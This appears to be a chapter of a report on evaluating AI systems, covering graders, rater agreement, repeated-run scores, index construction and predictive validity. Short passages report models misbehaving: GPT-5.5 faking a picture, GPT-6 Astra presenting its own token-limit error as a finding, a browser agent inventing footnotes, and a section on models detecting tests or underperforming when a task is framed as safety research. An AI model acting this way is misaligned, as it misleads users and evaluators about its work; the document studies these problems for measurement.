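Collecting these times is slow and expensive. A contributor to the discussion of *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that two of METR's incomplete sets of baselines took several researcher-years of work. Four attempts at a 16-hour task cost $6,400 at $100 an hour, so 50 such tasks would cost $320,000. A cheaper design has experts estimate the time for every task, then times people on a random 15 of them, for about $96,000. If the experts' estimates for those 15 tasks average 12 hours and people take 9, the tester can reduce the estimates for the other 35 by a quarter. The spread of the errors on the 15 timed tasks then shows how much uncertainty to add to the horizon.

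## Running the test and grading the work

Once a tester has collected tasks and timed people on them, someone has to run the system and decide whether its work is good enough. The choice of grader, the number of attempts, and the tools, time and money the system gets can each move a score by tens of points.

### Ways to grade

| Method | How it works | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic tests | a program checks the output | faults the test's writer didn't foresee; good work in an unexpected form | high to write and audit, very low per run |
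| Rubric | a grader marks a list of separate requirements | faults that no item covers; whether the whole is usable | expert time to write and to mark |
| Blind comparison | experts choose between the system's work and a person's without knowing which is which | whether either one is good enough to use | often hours of expert time per output |
| Model as judge | a language model marks the rubric or makes the comparison | faults it can't see or check; its own biases | low per output, plus expert grades to check it against |
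| Acceptance by the user | a client, employer or maintainer decides whether to take the work | faults that appear later; differences between users | high and slow |

Automatic tests are the easiest to repeat, so most benchmarks use them where possible. They can be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write a software project's tests to confirm one specific change, so the tests may reject a different but equally good solution. They can also be far too lenient. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of airline booking tasks. This can happen when the right response to some requests is to leave the booking alone and the test checks only the final state of the database. Running a do-nothing agent before testing any real system is an easy way to find such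 tasks.

A rubric suits work with many requirements, such as a report. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes how Upwork used rubrics for 322 jobs that human freelancers had already completed to the client's satisfaction. Expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 criteria for each job and labelled each one critical, important, optional or pitfall. A job that failed any critical criterion did not count as complete. Without such labels, a set of accounts that met 19 of 20 criteria would score 95%, even if the one it failed was that the totals be correct.

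Blind comparison doesn't require anyone to list the requirements in advance. GDPval's experts used this method, at an estimated $86 per review. A model's result depends on how good the human work it is compared with was, and a grader can prefer one report to another even when no client would accept either. Graders may also learn to recognise a model's layout and phrasing, in which case the comparison is no longer blind.

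A model judge costs much less than an expert but has many of the same weaknesses as the system it grades. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that a judge would have to open the 3D file and inspect its geometry to catch the picture GPT-5.5 faked in the bathroom project. The Center for AI Safety still has people evaluate every deliverable. Model judges may also favour a model's work over a person's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

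RAND tested five ways of building model graders, including a single rubric, a separate judgement on each criterion and automatic optimisation of the grader's prompt. Testers need expert grades to check whichever design they pick. Scale AI explains that PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce AI research papers, comes with a second test that compares its model judges with human experts.

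Expert grades on a random sample can also correct the judge's score. Suppose a judge accepts 300 of 500 outputs, or 60%. Experts regrade 60 of the accepted outputs and find 45 acceptable, then regrade 40 of the rejected outputs and find 4 acceptable. The corrected score is 0.6 × 45/60 + 0.4 × 4/40, which is 49%, give or take about 7 points. The 100 expert grades cost $8,600 at $86 each, compared with $43,000 for all 500. The tester should repeat this for each system, because a judge may be more lenient towards one model than another.

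### Code that passed the tests but failed review

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared the results of automatic tests with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide whether to merge a pull request (PR), or proposed change, into the main version of a program. METR had four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 changes. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote these changes for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

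The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as they normally do, and METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each one. They either accepted the change or asked for improvements and gave their main reason.

To find out how consistent such decisions are, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. They rated the average human change about 90% of the way to being ready, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

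The adjusted acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. The adjustment uses a rate of 68% based on only 47 changes, which has a 95% interval of about 54% to 80%. METR's published intervals leave out this uncertainty. Within that interval, the model in the example could have an adjusted score anywhere from 43% to 63%.

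Maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or contained bugs, and others because they broke code elsewhere. Many worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons differed between models:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more changes that passed without properly fixing the problem.
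- Claude Opus 4 had hardly any more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Many more of its failures, however, were only matters of code quality.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.
- GPT-5 passed nearly as many tests as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (61 and 63 of the 95), but its code quality was substantially worse.

The opposite error, a test that rejects good work, was rare in this sample. Maintainers reviewed solutions that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and would have accepted a solution to only one of those problems.

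The models benefited because maintainers overlooked missing tests, which they would usually ask a contributor to write. But each model had only one attempt, while a human developer normally revises a change after comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. Acceptance appeared to rise about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that led the field at release. All five models are more than a year old, so the rejection rate for current systems could be quite different.

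### Checking that graders agree

The maintainers' 68% shows why a tester should measure how much graders agree before relying on their grades. Usually, at least two people grade the same outputs independently. The percentage of outputs on which they agree can be misleading when most outputs get the same grade.

For example, two graders each accept 86 of 100 reports. They both accept 78 and both reject 6, so they agree on 84%. If each had accepted 86% of the reports at random, they would still have agreed on 0.86² + 0.14², or 75.9%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

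κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.759) / (1 − 0.759) ≈ 0.34

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these graders agree much less than 84% suggests.

The right statistic depends on how the tester organises the grading. Caban matches them as follows:

- Cohen's kappa is for two fixed graders who both put every output into categories such as pass and fail.
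- Fleiss' kappa is for three or more graders using such categories. The panel may change from one output to the next, as long as every output gets the same number of grades.
- Krippendorff's alpha also handles ratings on a scale, such as 1 to 5, and missing grades.
- The intraclass correlation is for two fixed graders who give continuous marks, such as a percentage.

Caban recommends an alpha of at least 0.67 for exploratory tests, 0.70 for scores about safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system. The two higher thresholds are Caban's own proposals. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation, and 26 of them reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the share across the field may differ.

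If agreement is low, the graders can discuss their disputes and rewrite the unclear rubric items. They should then grade a fresh sample, because they will naturally agree on the twenty reports they just discussed. Graders can also agree closely and still be wrong. For example, two graders who looked only at the bathroom picture would probably both accept it.

### Epoch AI's Automation Reports

Epoch AI judged AI systems by the standards it applies to its own staff. In its *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over three of his own tasks to AI, spending 30 to 60 minutes on each. All three attempts failed. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that, after about forty comments from Ho, still needed so many corrections that he would rather have started again.

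The larger project, the Epoch Automation Reports, followed in October. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each of the six models received roughly what a new employee would get, including its own workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

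Graders used a rubric based on Epoch's requirements for its employees' work, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended work, and models with openly available weights struggled even with well-defined tasks.

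GPT-6 Astra tested other AI models in a pilot experiment but set too low a limit on how many tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) each could use. As a result, 22% of the runs ended without an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who checked only that the experiment ran and produced a clear conclusion would have given it credit. Catching the mistake required asking why so many answers were missing.

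In one design task, Fable 5.1 was weakest at choosing what to leave out. It had many examples of Epoch's style but produced an overcrowded chart, while Epoch's own designer made a simple one.

Epoch removed a simpler task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Staff now partly automate chart-making in their daily work. Removing the task lowers the average score, as does the Remote Labor Index's exclusion of writing projects. If the 11 remaining tasks average 65% and the chart task would have scored 100%, keeping it would have raised the average to about 68%. Testers should publish how many tasks they retire, or readers may overlook the progress those tasks represent.

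In November, Hong reported results for six recent models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important findings.

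The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index may leave out skills that Epoch's work requires. Chance could also explain the gap, since an average over a small set of tasks is imprecise. If the gap typically varied by 20 points from task to task, the 95% interval for the average lead across 11 tasks would run from about 4 to 30 points. Fable 5.2 would then probably be the better choice for this kind of work, but its advantage could be slight. An employer with different work and standards might find no advantage.

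### Average, best-of-several and every-time scores

Epoch gave each model one attempt per task, which doesn't show how reliable the models are. Someone who delegates the same kind of job every day needs to know how often the system will do it correctly, and one success isn't enough to estimate that. In the chart task, for example, if the output is "usually acceptable on the first try," somebody still has to check every chart.

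A system that succeeds in 80% of independent attempts has an average score of 80%. Its every-time score over five attempts, the chance that all five succeed, is only about 33% (0.8⁵). Its best-of-five score, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 99.97%.

In practice, a model's attempts at the same task are rarely independent. A model may solve one task on every run and fail another every time, as GPT-5 did in METR's results. The table compares three systems that each average 80% on 100 tasks.

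| How successes are spread | Average | Best of five | Every time in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance on every task | 80% | 99.97% | 33% |
| always succeeds on 60 tasks, has a two-in-three chance on 30, always fails on 10 | 80% | 90% | 64% |
| always succeeds on 80 tasks, always fails on 20 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

A user would probably prefer the last system, since they can learn which jobs to give it. The tester can't distinguish the three systems by their average scores, or by their 80% time horizons, which are also based on average success. To tell them apart, the tester needs to run every task several times and publish the result of each run.

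Best-of-several is a fair measure when the user can easily recognise a correct result. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate five repairs and keep one that passes. Every-time scores matter more for tasks where one failure can do serious harm, such as paying invoices. The number of repeats should match the intended use. A system that prepares 20 independent payments a day, each with a 99% chance of being right, completes 82% of days without an error.

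### Tools, budgets and refusals

The tester should fix the running conditions, including the scaffold, before the first attempt and report them with the score. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the group significantly upgraded its scaffold for that benchmark in February 2026. If one model ran before the upgrade and another after, a reader can't tell from their scores how much of the difference comes from the models.

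Tools can change what a task tests. In February, Ho asked two agents to move an article from Google Docs to Substack, a newsletter site. This is the easier part of a job that also includes publishing on Epoch's own website and normally takes him about two hours. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy all the text at once and resorted to reading the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT's browser agent transferred the main text but made up the footnotes. Operating the screen caused much of the trouble. If the agents had received the article as a file and been able to upload it directly, the task would have tested how they handled text and footnotes more than how they used a browser.

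Time limits can favour one model over another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes of simulated running time per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. With a 45-minute limit, Sol would probably have fallen much further behind.

Spending limits can have a similar effect. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 481*, describes FrontierML, a set of 21 machine learning tasks in which an agent gets $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data. Stronger agents reliably improved their work when they had more money. A ranking at $10 may therefore hide differences that appear at $200, which is another reason to test at two budgets.

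Human testers can also make GPT-6 Astra's mistake with the token limit. If testers record why each run ended, they can separate wrong answers from runs that hit a limit, crashed or lost their connection. A sensible rule is to repeat runs that failed because of the testers' equipment and count the rest as failures. If many runs hit a limit, testers should raise it for every system and start again.

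Testers should count refusals separately from other failures. If a system refuses 8 of 100 tasks and completes 69 of the other 92, its success rate is 69% overall and 75% on the tasks it attempted. As with the two GDPx rankings, the lower number is more useful to a buyer, and the higher one is usually closer to the system's ability unless the refused tasks were the hardest. A developer may apply different safety filters in its app and in the version it sells to programmers, so the report should identify which version was tested.

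In many tests that involve a client, a language model plays the client, so the choice of model is another test condition. Caban cites an experiment on customer-service tasks for a shop in which success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers asked more questions and were more polite than real ones. They made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. A tester who can't afford to hire people for every run can hire them for a random sample of runs and check whether the scores match.

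### Models that recognise tests or hold back

A score is also a poor measure of ability if the system behaves differently during a test or doesn't try its best. Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. This doesn't mean that they changed their behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

A model might also do worse work without reporting it, depending on the purpose it infers for the task. Suppose a system completes 60% of the rubric items when the instructions describe a coding job as product development, but only 45% when they describe it as safety research. A tester who used only the second description would underestimate the system's ability.

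A tester can look for the same problem by running some tasks with two different stated purposes but the same files, tools and grading. If the scores differ by more than the normal variation between runs, the higher score is the better estimate of what the system can do. The report should include both scores, because the lower one is a better guide to the results people with that purpose will get.

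## Combining scores into a claim of generality

After grading, a tester usually has one score for each domain and must combine them into a single claim about general ability. The rule for combining them can matter as much as the scores. Suppose one system scores 95 out of 100 in eight domains and 10 in the other two, while another scores 70 in all ten.

| Rule | Uneven system | Even system | Uneven system after one weak domain rises to 30 |
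|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the scores and divide by ten | 78 | 70 | 80 |
| Geometric mean: multiply the scores and take the tenth root | 61 | 70 | 68 |
| Harmonic mean: divide ten by the sum of the reciprocals | 35 | 70 | 46 |
| Minimum: take the lowest score | 10 | 70 | 10 |

The uneven system ranks first only under the arithmetic mean. The choice of rule also affects how much an improvement counts. Raising one weak domain from 10 to 30 adds 2 points to the arithmetic mean and 11 to the harmonic mean. The minimum doesn't change, because the other weak domain is still at 10.

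All four rules give the same result for a system with full marks in every domain, so the choice of rule does not affect whether a system meets the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires 100% in ten domains. The choice does affect whether a system meets a lower threshold, and any statement about how close it is to AGI.

### When strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another

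Taking the arithmetic mean treats ten extra points as worth the same in every domain. This is reasonable if the user can divide up the work. A company could give the uneven system the eight kinds of work it does well and hire people for the other two. Tools can also fill a gap. For example, a system with poor memory can keep notes.

It is not reasonable if a single job needs the weak ability. Suppose a job has ten steps, one from each domain, and each score is the chance of completing that step, independent of the others. The uneven system would finish 0.7% of such jobs and the even system 2.8%. Each figure is lower than that system's worst domain score, so even the minimum score can overstate performance on work that combines many abilities.

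Some failures are also too serious to offset. If a legal assistant invents a citation in a court filing, good prose elsewhere doesn't make up for it. A tester can therefore set a minimum score for each essential domain and average scores only for systems that meet every minimum.

The definition of AGI should determine the rule for combining scores. A definition based on "most economically valuable work" permits trade-offs, because a system can fail at some jobs and still do most of them. A definition that requires everything a typical adult can do permits hardly any trade-offs.

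### A score that penalises uneven profiles

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that averaging lets a system appear general even if it completely lacks an essential ability. His alternative uses a family of means that includes all four rules in the table:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, and p sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p becomes ever more negative. Fourati doesn't choose a single value but averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1:

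Coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

The even system above still gets 70, and the uneven one gets about 59. GPT-5 drops from an arithmetic mean of 58 (or 57, using the domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues list) to a coherence score of 24, and GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7.

Most of GPT-5's drop comes from one domain, long-term memory storage, where it scored zero. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. If the replacement were 1% of full marks, the geometric mean would be about 39 and the coherence score about 36. No practical test of memory could distinguish a millionth from 1%, so the coherence score of 24 depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

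Fourati also simulates a model that scores 30 in memory storage but is otherwise identical to GPT-5. The change raises the arithmetic mean by 3 points and the coherence score by about 30. Someone who thinks an AGI must be able to remember may welcome that sensitivity, but the coherence score then mostly reflects memory, and the tester could publish the memory score instead.

The result also depends on how finely the tester divides abilities. GPT-5's score of 70 for on-the-spot reasoning is an average of five skills, and GPT-5 scored zero in one of them, adapting to changed rules. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of those skills would be 19 with the original weights and 5 with equal weights. If abilities were divided finely enough, nearly every system and most people would score zero in at least one.

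Fourati supports his measure by pointing out that GPT-5's coherence score of 24 is closer than its arithmetic mean of 58 to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on a set of puzzles depends on how hard the designers made them. An easier set could have matched the arithmetic mean. The measure is more useful as a warning, since a large gap between a system's average and its coherence score is a reason to look for the domain responsible.

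### The general factor in human testing

Psychologists have a different reason for combining scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single underlying quantity accounts for this pattern, and called it g, for general intelligence.

To look for such a factor, a researcher gives several tests to many people and calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. The researcher then uses factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden quantities that could produce those correlations. A closely related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation between people. If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, this sum captures (1 + 9 × 0.4) / 10, or 46%, of the variation, compared with 10% if they don't correlate at all.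 The figure is typically 40% to 60% in human test batteries, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

The statistical pattern is well established, and g predicts job performance and educational attainment, but the cause of the pattern is disputed. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson objected in 1916 that each test could draw on many small abilities, and that scores would correlate simply because the tests share some of them. Others argue that skills help one another develop, as reading helps build vocabulary. Under both of these alternatives, g is a useful summary of a person's scores but does not cause them.

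### Why correlated scores mean something else for models

Scores also correlate across AI models, but these correlations can arise without any shared general ability. Developers design each model to improve on the last, so early models do badly across benchmarks and later ones do well. Similarly, children with larger feet know more words, because both increase with age. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers train them with known benchmarks in mind.

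*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tried to separate these effects. It collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025, although only 42% of the possible scores were available. Across the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82. The five core benchmarks cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, coding and advanced science. For the 19 models with scores on all five, the first component captured 90% of the variation, far more than in people.

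The paper then removed the effect of release date by measuring how far each model was above or below the trend for its time. The component's share fell to 77%, so a large common factor remained. Ilić and Gignac analyzed a much larger sample, 591 models and 12 tests, and found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They preferred to call it "artificial general achievement", because the tests mostly measured acquired knowledge.

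The "fall" in the title is the decline in how much of the variation among models the first component captured on a set of four benchmarks. It captured 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among the reasoning models that followed. The paper suggests that developers had begun to specialise. But the 64% comes from four models, so one unusual model could have changed it greatly, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot confirm a second factor. Saturation may also explain part of the decline, since the best models' scores on GSM8K, one of the four benchmarks, varied little by mid-2024.

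The paper also reports that after it removed the general component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and it concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. Most of this negative correlation is an artefact. The five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the component, so each model's remainders must add up to about zero. Correlations among five such remainders average about −0.25 even if no ability trades off against another, and the paper's average is −0.24. The pairs that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school mathematics with coding.

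A strong general factor would not show that any model is general, because the method only analyses differences between models. If every model in a sample scored zero for storing memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, their memory scores would not correlate with any other scores, and the analysis would leave memory out. The factor would look just as strong even though every model lacked an essential ability.

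### Item-response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Averages are also hard to compare in practice, because developers rarely run all their models on the same benchmarks. A model tested only on hard benchmarks will have a lower average than an equally good model tested on easy ones. Item-response theory, which test makers use to compare people who answered different questions, corrects for this by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together.

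Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a similar method to AI, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Their equation is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals D is expected to score 50%.
- α is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope.
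- σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0% and 100%.

On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the equation predicts a score of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5. If the difficulty were 4, the predicted scores would be 0.1% and 2%, and the benchmark would hardly distinguish the two models.

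A computer program adjusts the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predictions match the real scores as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models tested on both sets of benchmarks. The resulting capabilities tracked METR's time horizons more closely than most single benchmarks did. They explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. Newer models do better on both measures, so part of that agreement probably reflects release date.

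Epoch AI publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum and no score that represents human ability, so it can rank models but can't identify an AGI. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. It cautions that a highly specialised model may get a low score, and that scores can change when new data arrive, even if nobody has retested the model.

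### What a tie leaves out

Small differences on the index may be due to chance. In Epoch AI's data on the leading models, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 (90% interval 142.6 to 147.3) and o1 scored 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7). Because the intervals overlap, o1 may have been just as capable. The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress.

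Models that tie may still be good at different things. The equation gives each model a single capability value, so it predicts that two models with the same value will score the same on each benchmark. If one is better at mathematics and the other at software, the equation treats the difference as error. Ho and colleagues found such errors for Claude models, which did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. They admit that one number cannot fully describe a model and chose it for simplicity.

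GPT-6 Astra is a good example. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these values:

| Model | General index | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | – | – |

Astra leads overall, but a company choosing a coding assistant would have reason to prefer Fable 5.1. Astra's mathematics value of 170 means that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general index of 170. That value is six points above Astra's software value, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the recent rate. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found the pattern described in its title in most generations of Claude, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing.

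These values measure models only relative to one another. Astra could have the same 164 even if every model were much worse at software than people, so we can't tell from its values whether it is closer to human experts in mathematics or in software.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on long knowledge-work tasks. Astra's overall rating was about 90 points higher, but Sol led all models on the quality of presentation. An index that gave enough weight to presentation could therefore rank Sol above Astra, so a claim that Astra is "the most capable model" is incomplete unless it names the index. Even a model that ranks high on a named index may not be good enough for a particular employer's work. Hong found that neither of the top two models on Epoch's index met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

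### Profiles of demands and abilities

José Hernández-Orallo, who criticised the ARC puzzles, and his colleagues assess tasks as well as systems in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They rate how much of each ability a task requires, then measure how well a system performs as each requirement increases.

For each new system:

1. The tester runs it on a collection of tasks that already have demand ratings.
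2. For each ability, the tester plots the rate of success against the level of demand. The curves give the system's ability profile.
3. A simple statistical model, the assessor, learns to predict from a task's demand ratings whether the system will succeed.

A language model rates the demands of each new task using written rubrics. The assessor then predicts the result before anyone runs the system on the task.

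Suppose two systems both have an average ability of 4 on a five-point scale. One has 5 for knowledge and 3 for reasoning, and the other has the reverse. A question about an obscure tax rule might demand level 4 knowledge and level 2 reasoning. Their profiles suggest that the first system is more likely to answer correctly, but their averages don't distinguish them. The tester also doesn't need a general rule for how far reasoning can make up for knowledge, because each task is rated for how much of each it needs.

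The assessors predicted success on individual tasks better than two kinds of model that did not use the ratings. One used embeddings, which are numerical representations of a task's text, and the other was a language model fine-tuned to make the predictions. The assessors' advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks they had not been trained on. This result matters most for a claim of generality, because such a claim is a prediction about tasks outside the test.

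The method depends on its list of abilities. If a job requires something that no rubric describes, such as noticing that a client has lost confidence, the profile can't account for it. The language model that rates the tasks may also misjudge what makes them hard for a machine. Success at predicting results on a new benchmark is stronger evidence about other benchmarks than about a week of office work. A tester can check whether the method also works for office work by having the assessor predict the outcomes of 100 real assignments, then comparing its predictions with the graded results.

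### Whether separate inferences add up

Even a good profile may not support a claim about the whole. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported steps in an argument don't automatically support the conclusion drawn from both. He writes this as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the result of making C₁ and then C₂. Warr means that the evidence for an inference is sufficient for its intended use. C₁ and C₂ can be combined only if the conclusion of C₁ matches the starting point of C₂ in system, cases, conditions, outcome measured and period.

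In one invented example, a model in one study correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant texts. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos from a product that searches for its own sources. Both results are correct, but they don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because neither study measured omissions. If the product's search misses a controlling case on 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't look for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos are defective.

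The steps can also fail when the studies match perfectly. Reynolds describes reviewers who catch 90% of defects on average, but a different share for each system. The following figures, chosen for illustration, show how much this can matter:

| | Higher-scoring system | Lower-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts per 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Defects left if reviewers catch 90% from each | 1 | 4 |
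| Defects reviewers actually catch | 6 | 39 |
| Defects actually left | 4 | 1 |

Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. The higher-scoring system makes fewer mistakes, but those mistakes are harder to spot, so its final memos are worse. Combining the two averages therefore ranks the systems in the wrong order, even though each average is accurate.

A system's scores in separate domains don't determine how often it can complete jobs that combine them. Suppose it scores 95% in each of ten domains, so its average is 95% however the domains are weighted. If a job needs all ten abilities, and each part is as hard as the corresponding test, the system could complete anywhere from 50% to 95% of such jobs. It would complete 95% if the failures in every domain fell on the same jobs, about 60% if the failures were independent, and 50% if no job had more than one failure. To support a claim of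 generality, the tester therefore has to include tasks that combine the abilities.

Adding more domains doesn't necessarily strengthen a claim of generality. Good results in law, mathematics and coding fit the hypothesis that a system is generally capable, but Reynolds points out that they also fit narrower hypotheses, for example that the system is good at short tasks in familiar formats. A good result on another test in the same format would fit both. A task that lasts three days, or one with instructions that change halfway through, could distinguish between the hypotheses.

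One could object that the principle is trivial, since no careful person thinks that evidence transfers automatically. Reynolds accepts that existing theories of test validity can accommodate it, and presents his contribution as a procedure for checking whether evidence transfers. He also cites evidence that people ignore the principle in practice. Magesh and colleagues studied legal research products whose makers had advertised them as free of hallucinations because they searched trusted databases, and found that two of the products hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

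A stronger objection is that benchmark scores predict one another. If they correlate at 0.82 on average, high scores in nine domains are some evidence about a tenth. Reynolds's principle is compatible with this, since he denies only that the inference is automatic and allows that evidence can accumulate when researchers test each connection. But he doesn't estimate how often the connections fail or how large the errors usually are, so testers can't use his argument to decide how much to discount a broad set of good results.

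A tester can measure this by leaving out one domain at a time. The tester takes perhaps 30 models released within a few months of one another, so that release date explains little, and predicts each model's score in the missing domain from its scores in the other nine. The baseline is to predict the missing domain's average score for every model. If using the nine scores reduces the typical error from 12 points to 3, those scores contain useful information about abilities they did not directly measure. If the error hardly changes, they support a claim about those nine domains and little else. Even a good result would apply to domains like the ten tested, but not necessarily to work that benchmarks have never covered.

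Direct evidence may be enough for a particular decision, without a claim about general ability. For example, a law firm that produces memos with an AI product can check a random sample of them after review and decide whether to keep using the product, without knowing whether the underlying model has general legal ability. The result would support a claim only about memos of that kind, produced with the same version of the product and the same review process.

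## Checking test scores against performance in use

The only way to find out whether a test has predictive validity is to compare its scores with performance in use. When METR introduced time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, conceded that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". AI companies and outside researchers have since published data that help, but people often use these data to answer the wrong question. Three different gaps can separate a high score from an economic effect:

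- Test to task: the system passes the test but fails similar tasks that people give it at work.
- Task to job: the system completes many of the tasks in a job, but the job takes almost as long as before because people still have to choose the tasks, check the results and do the rest.
- Job to economic output: people do their jobs faster, but customers don't get more or better products.

A system that passes 90% of a software repair test might complete half of a company's own repairs, save its programmers a tenth of their week and add nothing to sales. All four figures could be correct. Flat sales would not show that the test was bad, because the benefit could have been lost between the test and the company's repairs, between the repairs and the time saved, or between the time saved and sales.

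### A procedure for testing predictive validity

1. Before anyone uses the system, the tester writes down what the benchmark score predicts, with a range and a date.
2. The tester draws a random sample of the tasks that arrive at the workplace, and chance decides which of them go to the system.
3. For each task, the tester records whether the system succeeded alone, succeeded with help or failed, and how long people spent on it.
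4. The tester compares the results with the forecast and looks for other explanations of any difference.

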